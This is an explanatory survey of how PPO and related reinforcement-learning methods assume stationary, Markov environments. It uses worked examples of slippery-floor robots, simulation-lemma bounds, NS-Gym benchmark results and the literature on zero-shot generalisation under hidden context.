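# Generalisation of reinforcement-learning policies to non-stationary environments

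## What do PPO and similar methods assume about the environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, here a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action. Most training happens in simulators, where a robot can fall repeatedly without being damaged. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is one of the standard ways to train such a policy, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks it among the most popular algorithms that learn from data collected by the current policy.

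In a non-stationary environment, the rules governing the dynamics, rewards or observations change over time. For example, a floor gets wet, a motor wears out, or a sensor loses calibration. Policies that scored well in training can do badly after such a change, and so can policies whose observations leave out something important. Both problems stem from the mathematical model that PPO and similar methods use.

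### The Markov decision process

Suppose a legged robot in a simulator walks over ground whose friction varies. At each time step, the robot is in a state $s$, which consists of its joint angles, their speeds, and the height and tilt of its body. It takes an action $a$, a set of torques for its motors. The simulator then computes the next state $s'$ and a reward, for instance the forward speed minus a small penalty for energy use. Friction determines whether a push moves the body forward or just makes the foot slide.

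The usual formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma \rangle$: the set of states, the set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$, the expected reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to maximise the expected discounted return,

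$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts in that state and follows that policy.

Two separate conditions hide in this notation. The Markov assumption is that the current observation $o_t$ and action suffice to predict the next observation and reward, so that the earlier history adds nothing:

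$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t)$$

In the textbook process the agent observes the whole state, so $o_t = s_t$ and the condition holds by construction. Stationarity is the condition that the rules themselves stay the same at every time $t$:

$$p_t(s' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s, a) \quad \text{and} \quad r_t(s,a) = r(s,a)$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) lists stationarity, along with bounded rewards, as an explicit assumption in the proofs that reinforcement-learning algorithms converge to the optimal values.

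The Markov assumption and stationarity can each fail while the other holds. Suppose friction falls over the winter on a fixed schedule. On any given day, the current state and action still determine the odds for the next state, so the Markov assumption holds. But the dynamics are not stationary, because the same push has different odds of producing a given next state in October and January. Now suppose friction never changes, but the robot's sensors report joint angles without speeds. The physics are stationary, but the Markov assumption fails because a leg at a given angle may be swinging forwards or backwards, and the robot needs the previous reading to tell which. The two failures are harder to separate when friction varies at random and the robot cannot observe it. Earlier slips then help predict the next one, and both conditions fail together.

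A finite Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Padakandla points out that without stationarity, such a policy may no longer be optimal, and the search must include policies that depend on the whole history and the time, a space far too large to search directly. Basic PPO searches only among fixed policies that map the current observation to an action.

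### One cycle of PPO

PPO is a policy-gradient method that adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the policy network in the direction that should raise the expected return. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the cycle that most later versions follow.

The current policy, with weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, first acts in $N$ parallel copies of the environment for $T$ steps each. A second network, the critic, predicts the future reward $V(s)$ from each state along the way. Comparing its predictions before and after a step gives an error,

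$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic predicts 10 both before and after a step that paid a reward of 1, then $\delta_t = 1 + 0.99 \times 10 - 10 = 0.9$, so the step went better than expected. The algorithm adds up these errors over the rest of the recorded stretch to estimate the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

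$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate depends on the rewards received later and how much on the critic's predictions.

The policy now has to change so that actions with positive advantages become more likely. PPO measures the change by the ratio of new to old probability for each action in the batch, which starts at 1:

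$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\text{probability of } a_t \text{ in state } s_t \text{ under the new weights } \theta}{\text{probability of } a_t \text{ in state } s_t \text{ under the old weights } \theta_{\text{old}}}$$

It then maximises the clipped objective, an average over the batch:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\!\left[\min\!\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

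If the clip setting $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action with a positive advantage with probability 0.30, raising that probability increases the action's term in the objective until the probability reaches $1.2 \times 0.30 = 0.36$. Beyond that the term is flat, so it gives no incentive to go further. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at $0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.24$. The minimum in the formula deliberately makes the clipping one-sided. For example, if updates from other samples have lowered the probability of an action with a positive advantage to 0.20, the clip does not apply, and the full gradient pushes the probability back up.

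The optimiser runs through the batch several times in small random portions, or minibatches. When the policy and critic networks share weights, the objective also includes the critic's squared prediction error. It often includes a bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore. After these passes, the new weights become $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and the algorithm discards the batch and collects new experience.

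PPO uses clipping because it makes several passes over each batch of data. A plain policy-gradient method takes one step per batch, and Schulman and colleagues found that taking several often changes the policy enough to ruin it. They compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, training each variant on each task for a million timesteps in three runs with different random seeds. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. A clip of 0.2 averaged 0.82, while clips of 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, in large part because of a very low score on one task. The physics stayed fixed in all seven tasks, so the comparison tests the stability of learning but not how PPO handles change.

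Clipping does not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. OpenAI's teaching documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that the two can still end up too far apart, so OpenAI's code stops the passes early once the average distance between them exceeds a threshold. As Liu (2026) explains in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, for a single action with a positive advantage, every ratio from $1+\epsilon$ upwards maximises the objective equally well, so nothing in that term pulls the ratio back. The ratio usually stays moderate for other reasons, including that it starts at 1 and that noisy advantages come out positive in one sample and negative in the next.

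An overshoot can happen when a policy chooses between two actions, a good one with probability 0.30 and a bad one with probability 0.70. Samples of the good action stop raising its probability at 0.36, but samples of the bad action keep lowering its probability until it reaches $0.8 \times 0.70 = 0.56$. The good action then has probability 0.44, a ratio of 1.47 despite the clip at 1.2. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) attributes the overshoots it measured to this kind of cause, in which the clip removes one sample's incentive but the overall objective can still drive that sample's ratio further out. The largest ratios went well past 1.2 on almost all of its tasks. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) recorded a maximum ratio of about 4.48 and a minimum of about 0.007 on a simulated four-legged robot with a clip of only 0.1, and the ratios kept growing as the number of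 passes over each batch increased.

### Where the assumptions enter

Time is not an input to any part of this cycle. The policy and critic take only the current observation, so a given observation produces the same action probabilities and predicted value whatever the friction is.

Suppose the robot spends half its training on dry ground, where a certain state is worth 10, and half on ice, where the same state is worth 4. A critic that minimises squared error will settle near 7. Steps on dry ground then look about 3 better than expected and steps on ice about 3 worse, whichever action the robot took. These errors cancel on average, since the policy cannot match its actions to friction it does not observe. They still add noise, which can easily be larger than the real differences between actions.

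A sudden change causes a different problem, because a critic trained on dry ground keeps predicting 10 for states that are now worth 4. The step in the earlier example still gets an error of 0.9, because the critic overrates the states both before and after it, and the coming fall appears only in later terms of the sum. Over a whole batch, most actions look worse than they should. Older policy-gradient methods tolerate this error if it is uniform, because adding the same constant to every advantage doesn't change their expected update. PPO doesn't tolerate it in general, because such a shift can move the optimum of the clipped objective, as Liu shows. Many implementations first subtract the batch's average advantage, which removes a uniform error but not one that varies between states.

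Methods that learn action values, such as Q-learning, assume the same decision process as PPO and need the same two conditions for their guarantees.

### Ways in which an environment can change

The most basic distinction between non-stationary environments is which component changes. For a walking robot, a wet floor changes the dynamics, $p$. An operator who now wants the robot to walk slowly changes the reward, $r$, but not the dynamics. A tilt sensor that reads three degrees too high changes only the observation. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) isolates this last case. The agent receives $o_t = s_t + b$, where $b$ is an unknown offset, while the dynamics and reward stay as they were in training. The set of available actions can change too. Khetarpal and colleagues found that most research varies the dynamics,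 the reward or both, and knew of no method that lets every component change at once.

These differences matter because each change affects a different part of what the agent learned. After a change of reward, the robot's experience of which torques produce which movements is still correct, and only its value estimates are wrong. After a change of dynamics, that experience is misleading. With the faulty tilt sensor, the robot may have a good policy but apply it to the wrong state.

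Changes also differ in speed. Padakandla describes abrupt change by a series of changepoints $T_1, T_2, \dots$ between which the rules hold still:

$$p_t(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} p_0(s' \mid s,a), & t < T_1 \\ p_1(s' \mid s,a), & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \ \vdots \end{cases}$$

An environment is stationary if it has no changepoints; at the other extreme, it has one at every step and never stays constant. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a single changepoint, shifting the friction and joint damping of simulated robots halfway through training.

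Gradual change has no such moment. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, let an unobserved parameter drift along a noisy wave. In one environment, the parameter set the probability that the floor was "slippery" and a random action replaced the agent's choice; in another, it set the mass of a simulated body. Because the wave returned to earlier values, the change was also recurring, and old knowledge became useful again. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that an agent relying on past experience can find old evidence still accurate and recent evidence already out of date.

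It also matters whether the environment changes within an episode or between episodes. Training usually proceeds in episodes, which begin with a reset and end with a fall, a success or a time limit. In Ada and colleagues' main set-up, the sensor offset stays constant within an episode and differs between episodes. A robot that steps from concrete onto ice in mid-stride has a harder task, because it must change its behaviour within the episode. How fast a change looks depends on the timescale. Chua and colleagues altered the body's mass once every ten episodes, so the mass counts as drifting continually over the whole of training but was constant within each episode.

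Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive if it happens regardless of what the agent does, and active if the agent's behaviour affects it, as when a robot polishes the floor smooth by walking over it. The great majority of the experiments they reviewed were passive. Using passive change makes results easier to compare, but leaves out much of what happens when other learning agents share the environment and respond to each other.

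### Hidden context

Many of these changes become ordinary physics again once the description of the state is complete. Call the friction $\mu$. The rule that seemed to change over time is then one fixed rule with an extra input:

$$p_t(s' \mid s,a) = p(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t)$$

Say that a certain push-off holds 95 times in 100 on dry ground and 40 times in 100 on ice. An agent that does not observe friction finds that the same action in the same state works 95% of the time for weeks and then 40% of the time. An agent that does observe it has two different states, each with its own constant odds. Friction is here a hidden context: an unobserved variable that determines how the environment behaves. If friction itself moves by a fixed rule $p(\mu' \mid \mu)$, then the enlarged state $(s, \mu)$ satisfies both of the conditions above,

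$$p(s', \mu' \mid s, \mu, a) = p(s' \mid s, \mu, a)\; p(\mu' \mid \mu)$$

and the theory of the ordinary Markov decision process applies to it in full.

Khetarpal and colleagues state the general result, with time instead of friction as the hidden variable. Any process whose dynamics and rewards change over time can be rewritten as a stationary one with the state $[s, t]$, of which the agent observes only $s$. So "the world changed" and "the agent cannot see part of the world" may both describe the same data. A robot may be unable to tell a floor that has become slippery from one that always had slippery patches its sensors miss, because it lacks the same information in both cases.

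One of the original PPO experiments shows that a change matters little when the agent can observe it. Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run to a target that moved to a random new place every 200 steps, or as soon as the robot reached it. The right behaviour changed abruptly many times, but the policy could observe the target's position, and once trained, it turned and ran to each new spot. If the position had been hidden, the same task would have looked like one whose reward changes without warning.

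Including the context in the formal state does not mean the agent can observe it. In Ada and colleagues' set-up, infinitely many combinations of true state and sensor offset produce the same reading, and the agent can narrow them down only from a sequence of actions and their effects. To do this, a policy needs some form of memory, which raises the wider problem of partial observability.

More fundamentally, the rewriting makes the problem formally stationary but does not ensure that the network learns a good policy for contexts outside the training range. Suppose training covered friction values from 0.4 to 1.0 and the robot now meets 0.1. Even if a sensor reports this value exactly, the network has not been trained on inputs like it. An optimal policy for $(s, 0.1)$ exists, but training gave the network no reason to approximate it, so the network extrapolates. Time is an extreme case because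 it never repeats, so every future $[s, t]$ is new.

Future contexts must therefore be related to past ones in some way. Theorists assume that the environment's rules change slowly, stay fixed for long periods, or change by a limited total amount. Experimenters commonly assume that all tasks, in training and in testing, come from one fixed distribution. Khetarpal and colleagues note that methods which rely on this assumption often do nothing to prepare for tasks from outside that distribution. How far such a method generalises depends on whether the assumption holds where the policy will be used, which cannot be determined from the training score.

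### Frozen policies and continuing learners

Research papers do not always distinguish between two kinds of agent that can face a changed environment. A frozen policy has fixed weights $\theta$ after training, so $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t$. A continuing learner keeps updating its weights while the environment changes, so it may have $\theta_{t+1} \neq \theta_t$ after each new piece of experience.

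A frozen policy does badly in a new situation either because its input lacks the information needed to distinguish that situation from the old one, or because the information is there but training never covered the case. It cannot learn from failure, so after taking the same slip-prone step on ice a thousand times, it is just as likely to take that step again from the same input. Tests of frozen policies in environments not seen in training measure zero-shot generalisation, which is performance without further learning. Run and Ding's survey covers policies with fixed weights that can still adapt because their input includes a record of recent actions and rewards.

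An agent that keeps learning can adapt to new conditions, but only after gathering experience of them, and it receives less reward in the meantime. OpenAI's implementation of PPO collects 4,000 steps per update by default. If the ground changes every 2,000 steps, each batch mixes two surfaces and the update suits their average. With changes every 100,000 steps, the agent has about 25 updates to adapt to each surface. Continued training can also overwrite skills that the agent will need when old conditions return, and after long training a network may suffer loss of plasticity, a decline in its ability to learn anything new.

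Results from Duan and colleagues illustrate how slow recovery can be. Their agents used Soft Actor-Critic, which, unlike PPO, stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. With a standard scheme that replays the most surprising experiences most often, a simulated running robot averaged a reward of about 11,800 when nothing changed. In the first 100,000 steps after friction and damping shifted by twice the study's usual amount, it averaged about 5,200, even though it kept learning. Duan and colleagues' explanation is that once the value estimates fit the new conditions, experiences from before the change look the most surprising, so the scheme keeps replaying them. PPO avoids this problem because it discards each batch, but what it learned from those batches stays in the weights of the policy and the critic.

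The distinction also determines what an experiment can show. If an agent recovers from a change only because its weights kept updating, the result doesn't show how the same network would have performed with frozen weights, a point that Run and Ding stress. Similarly, if a frozen policy copes with a range of surfaces because training included them, the result doesn't show whether PPO could have adapted to a surface absent from training.

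## Why does a trained policy fail when the environment changes?

A frozen policy responds to each observation as it did in training, so its return often falls when the environment changes. The return can also fall because the new conditions are harder for every policy, even if this one still acts well.

### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

Suppose a robot can reach a goal by two routes. The short route crosses five slippery steps and gives a reward of 1 on arrival, but a slip on any step ends the episode with no reward. The safe route always gives a reward of 0.7. If the robot slips with probability $p$ on each step, the short route's expected reward is $(1-p)^5$.

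During training $p$ is 0.02, so the short route has an expected return of $0.98^5 = 0.904$ and the policy learns to take it. When $p$ rises to 0.10, the frozen policy cannot observe the change and still takes the short route, so its expected return falls to $0.9^5 = 0.590$.

Even a policy with perfect information would now get only 0.7, by taking the safe route. So no policy could have avoided $0.904 - 0.7 = 0.204$ of the fall. The other $0.7 - 0.590 = 0.110$ is lost because the policy did not switch. More generally, let $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ be expected returns before and after the change, $\pi$ the trained policy, and $\pi^*$ the best policy for the new conditions. Then

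$$J_{\text{old}}(\pi) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \underbrace{J_{\text{old}}(\pi) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi^*)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{new}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi)}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

The avoidable part is the policy's regret, the gap between the reward it obtained and the best it could have obtained. Regret is never negative, but the unavoidable part can be negative if the change makes the task easier.

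The two routes are equally good when $p$ is about 0.069. If $p$ had risen only to 0.05, the return would have fallen by 0.130, but the short route would have remained the better choice, so the regret would have been zero. A drop in return therefore doesn't show that a policy needs replacing. To find the regret, a researcher also needs the best possible return under the new conditions, which is easy to calculate for two routes but rarely available for a walking robot.

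### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much a fixed policy's return can change when the dynamics change. Let $V(s)$ and $\hat V(s)$ be the policy's values under the old and new dynamics, and let $P(s' \mid s)$ and $\hat P(s' \mid s)$ be the next-state probabilities, averaged over the policy's actions. The rewards stay the same and lie between 0 and 1, so every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions over all states, where total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

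A value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel in the difference between the two values, which leaves

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big]\hat V(s')$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in value at any state. The sum over value differences, with its factor $\gamma$, is at most $\gamma\Delta$. In the sum over probability differences, the change moves at most $\epsilon$ of the probability, at worst from a next state worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ to one worth nothing, so it contributes at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

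$$\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99$, while the largest possible return is 100. Under the lemma, a change that redirects one transition in a hundred could therefore destroy almost the whole return or make no difference, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. The version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a constant twice as large, which would give 198. But it averages the change over the states and actions that the policy visits, so it shows that altered physics in places the robot never goes does not reduce the return.

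Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness to the recursion, which lets the process lose a fresh 1% of its probability at every step. After 200 steps it would have lost 200%. They instead follow the overlap between the two distributions of states, which is still at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps, and obtain

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$$

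For the same numbers, this bound is about 49.7. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. Under the old dynamics, the agent stays in the first state for ever. Under the new dynamics, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving permanently to the second. Its return falls from 100 to about 50.3, and no action could have prevented any of that loss.

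Lobel and Parr also show that a policy that is optimal under one set of dynamics has at most twice this much regret under the other. That limit is 99.5 here, so even the tight bound gives almost no information about the avoidable part.

These bounds are weak largely because horizons are long. The two-route example has only five steps, the slip probability changes by 0.08 on each, and the return cannot exceed 1. The recursive argument therefore limits the fall in return to $5 \times 0.08 = 0.40$ and the overlap argument limits it to $1 - 0.92^5 = 0.341$, not far above the actual fall of 0.314. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements must come from the learning objective, the quantity that training optimises, rather than from a tighter analysis of the gap.

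### Measured losses in NS-Gym

For long tasks, then, researchers have to measure the loss. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for doing so. It wraps tasks from Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated environments, and alters physical parameters such as mass, gravity or engine power. A scheduler sets when a parameter changes, and a separate piece of code sets how. Agents train in the unchanged task and encounter the changes only in testing.

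The experimenter also chooses what to tell the agent about a change: nothing, a flag showing that a parameter has changed, or the flag and the size of the change. If the agent plans ahead, the experimenter can give it an up-to-date copy of the simulator too. None of this helps an ordinary frozen policy, which has no input for a notification and never learned to respond to one.

Keplinger and colleagues tested PPO, A2C and DDPG without notifying the agents of changes. A2C is a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO and has no clipping, while DDPG learns action values and works only with continuous actions. In Pendulum, the agent has to hold a pendulum upright. In Acrobot, it swings the free end of a double pendulum above a certain height, and in MountainCar it rocks a weak car back and forth to get out of a valley. Some tests made a single change at the start of the episode. In others, the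 environment changed at every step: the pendulum's mass grew by 0.01, the mass of one Acrobot link grew by 0.1, and the car's engine lost a tenth of its remaining power. The table gives the average reward per episode, where higher is better.

| Task and condition | PPO | DDPG | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, mass 1 (unchanged) | −153 | −148 | −782 |
| Pendulum, mass 1.5 | −236 | −197 | −1,249 |
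| Pendulum, mass 2 | −321 | −677 | −1,310 |
| Pendulum, mass growing | −4,095 | −5,168 | −11,334 |
| Acrobot, link mass 1 (unchanged) | −77 | n/a | −83 |
| Acrobot, link mass 1.5 | −99 | n/a | −98 |
| Acrobot, link mass 0.5 | −85 | n/a | −79 |
| Acrobot, link mass growing | −187 | n/a | −227 |
| MountainCar, power 0.0015 (unchanged) | −61 | 94 | −9 |
| MountainCar, power 0.001125 | −99 | 89 | −100 |
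| MountainCar, power 0.00225 | −100 | 95 | 95 |
| MountainCar, power shrinking | −99 | −91 | −100 |

On Pendulum, PPO's penalty grew by about half when the mass rose to 1.5 and roughly doubled when it rose to 2. DDPG did slightly better than PPO in the unchanged task and at mass 1.5, but its penalty more than quadrupled at mass 2. Neither its training score nor its response to the milder change would have predicted that increase.

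PPO's policy scored −321 at mass 2, so DDPG's policy had a regret, or avoidable loss, of at least 356. How much of PPO's own loss was avoidable is unknown. With the lighter Acrobot link, PPO did somewhat worse than before and A2C did slightly better, so whether the change helped or hurt depended on the policy as well as on the physics.

The MountainCar results are easy to misread. In Gymnasium's standard continuous version, the agent earns 100 for getting out and pays a small charge for using the engine. A score near 94 therefore means a quick escape, and a score near −100 means pushing hard for the whole episode and getting nowhere. By this reading PPO and A2C were already failing with the engine they had trained on, and PPO's drop from −61 to −99 is one kind of failure turning into another. More power rescued A2C's policy but not PPO's, which puts PPO's regret at that setting at 195 or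 more. (Keplinger and colleagues describe these changes as halving and doubling the power, but the values beside their results are 0.75 and 1.5 times the original.)

The continuous tests are harder to interpret. A standard Pendulum episode lasts 200 steps and the worst possible reward per step is about −16.3, so no score should be below about −3,255. All three scores are lower, so the episodes must have been longer, but Keplinger and colleagues do not give their length. The scores therefore do not establish that continuous change made PPO 27 times worse. In MountainCar, the shrinking engine can add at most 0.015 to the car's speed over the whole episode. With the standard constants, the car needs a speed of about 0.057 at the bottom of the valley to coast out, so no policy could have escaped. The best possible score was therefore 0, achieved by leaving the engine off and incurring no penalty.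 DDPG's score fell from 94 to −91. The 94-point drop to 0 was unavoidable, and the remaining 91 points were regret. In Acrobot, the growing link reaches almost 20 times its original mass by step 187.

NS-Gym's evaluation tools have the same problem. Keplinger and colleagues define regret against the best policy for the changed environment, but note that this policy is typically unknown. Their substitute, "ensemble regret", compares the rewards of a group of policies before and after the change, so it measures the total fall in reward without separating the avoidable part from the unavoidable part.

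Another NS-Gym task shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and each move goes in the intended direction with a set probability, initially 0.7. An agent trained with DDQN, a form of Q-learning, was not told when this probability changed. It reached the goal in 66% of episodes when the probability fell to 0.6 and in 91% when it rose to 0.8. The two changes are equally large in total variation, so the simulation lemma gives the same bound for both.

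### Overfitting to the training environments

All of these policies were trained under a single set of conditions. An obvious remedy is to train a policy under many conditions and hope that it copes with new ones without further training, which is called zero-shot generalisation. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this matters even for agents that will keep learning, because they have to behave tolerably as soon as they are released. A frozen policy is also easier to audit, since every update to the weights could mean repeating the checks.

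Kirk and colleagues formalise the problem with a contextual Markov decision process. A context $c$, such as a friction value or the random seed that generates a game level, determines the dynamics, the reward and the starting state. The agent trains on one set of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and its score is its average return on another, $C_{\text{test}}$, on which it is not allowed to train. The context must stay constant within an episode. This requirement fits NS-Gym's single changes reasonably well but not its continuous ones.

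Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, is a standard test of generalisation. An agent trains on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps, then plays test levels drawn from the game's full range. The same generator produces both sets of levels, so the rules of the game stay the same. Policies still often do much worse on the new levels because they overfit, relying on details of the training levels that do not carry over. For instance, a network might associate a particular background with the correct route through one level. If this approach works in all 200 levels, the training reward does not favour a more general rule.

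Overfitting went unnoticed in much of the field because common benchmarks test a policy in the same environment it trained in. According to Kirk and colleagues, policies developed this way perform badly on even slightly altered versions of that environment and often fail from random starting points that did not occur in training.

The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap,

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

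A small gap between training and test scores can be misleading. A policy that scores 9 in training and 6 in testing has a larger gap than one that scores 4 in both, but it does better on the test. A policy that acts at random would have a gap of about zero. If the test levels are harder, part of the gap is unavoidable, like the 0.204 in the two-route example. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods mainly by their test score on a specific kind of problem and using the gap as a supplement, for example to choose between methods with similar test scores.

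Any method for generalising to new contexts needs an assumption about how they relate to old ones. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) explicitly assumes that the dynamics and rewards vary smoothly with a context parameter. The method approximates them by a straight line around the parameter's training value and uses this to generate artificial experience for nearby values. This should work for slightly lower friction, but it gives no reason to expect success at the point where a foot starts to slip.

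### Uncertainty about which environment the agent is in

Overfitting also occurs in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning has an additional problem. An agent trained in only a few environments is uncertain how a new one works, and the policy that was best in training may perform poorly under this uncertainty.

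Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training favours the maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have been better, even though this was the worse strategy in every training zoo. The map shows exactly where the otters are, so the robot's observations are complete, but it lacks enough experience to interpret them.

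Formally, let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent experienced in training. Many environments $M$ are consistent with $\mathcal{D}$, and each has a probability $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$. The best policy for a test episode is the one with the highest average return over all of them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The agent does not observe which $M$ it is in, so $M$ acts as a hidden context. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge rather than from chance in the environment. Standard methods instead optimise the return as if the training environments were the only ones.

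Ghosh and colleagues used deep Q-learning to train an agent to label 10,000 pictures of clothing. For each picture, the agent guessed until it was right or had used 20 guesses, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. On new pictures, if its first guess was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of guesses. Two modified agents did equally well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

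Suppose an agent has up to 20 guesses to label a new picture and loses a point for each wrong one. The training data suggest that the picture is a shirt with probability 0.6 and a coat with probability 0.4. Always guessing "shirt" loses 20 points in 40% of cases, an average of 8. Trying "shirt" and then "coat" loses only 0.4 on average, but the agent has to remember its first guess. Without memory, its best strategy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, which loses about 0.98 on average. Supervised learning avoids this problem because it allows only one guess, so "shirt" is the best answer.

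PPO's bonus for randomness doesn't guarantee that a policy will generalise. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a general preference for random actions can still do arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. For example, an agent should explore an unfamiliar maze but go straight to the exit of one it knows.

LEEP trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels. It penalises each policy for differing from a combined policy, which gives some probability to any action that at least one of the four favours, so the combined policy acts more randomly where they disagree. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels and five seeds, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels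 fell during training to below that of the untrained, random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

These results support the argument but don't settle it. Ghosh and colleagues picked the four games because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them. A combination of four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO on new mazes, though by less than LEEP did, so some of LEEP's gain comes from combining several networks. The theory assumes that $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ gives the true environment its proper probability. If friction falls to a level that seemed impossible given the training data, even the best policy for the epistemic POMDP has no performance guarantee.

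Later work has developed the remedy but has not isolated the cause. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) train several networks to copy a finished policy, then combine the copies. When the copies learned from varied data, the ensemble generalised significantly better than the original policy. Uncertainty about the environment could explain this, but so could averaging out the errors each network makes on unfamiliar inputs. Testing this directly would require varying the uncertainty while keeping the number of networks the same. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models, arguing that revisiting earlier steps helps when the model is uncertain which problem it faces.

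### One cautious policy or one that identifies the condition

An agent that may meet several conditions can use one policy that is acceptable in all of them, or it can identify the current condition and act accordingly. Suppose the slip probability in the two-route example is 0.02 on half of all days and 0.10 on the rest. Always taking the short route earns 0.747 on average but only 0.590 on bad days, while the safe route earns 0.7 every day. The better fixed choice therefore depends on whether the average or the worst case matters more. An agent that always identified the condition correctly would earn 0.802 on average, about 0.055 more per trip than one that always took the short route.

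Having to identify the surface from evidence is less useful than knowing it in advance, because the evidence can be misleading. Suppose the robot can first take ten practice steps on the same surface without reducing its return. Its best rule is to take the short route if it never slips during practice and the safe route otherwise. But it has a 35% chance of not slipping in ten steps on a bad day, and an 18% chance of slipping at least once on a good day. Its average return is 0.764, so the ten steps provide less than a third of the possible gain. If practice reduced the return by more than 0.017 in total, the robot would do better to skip it.

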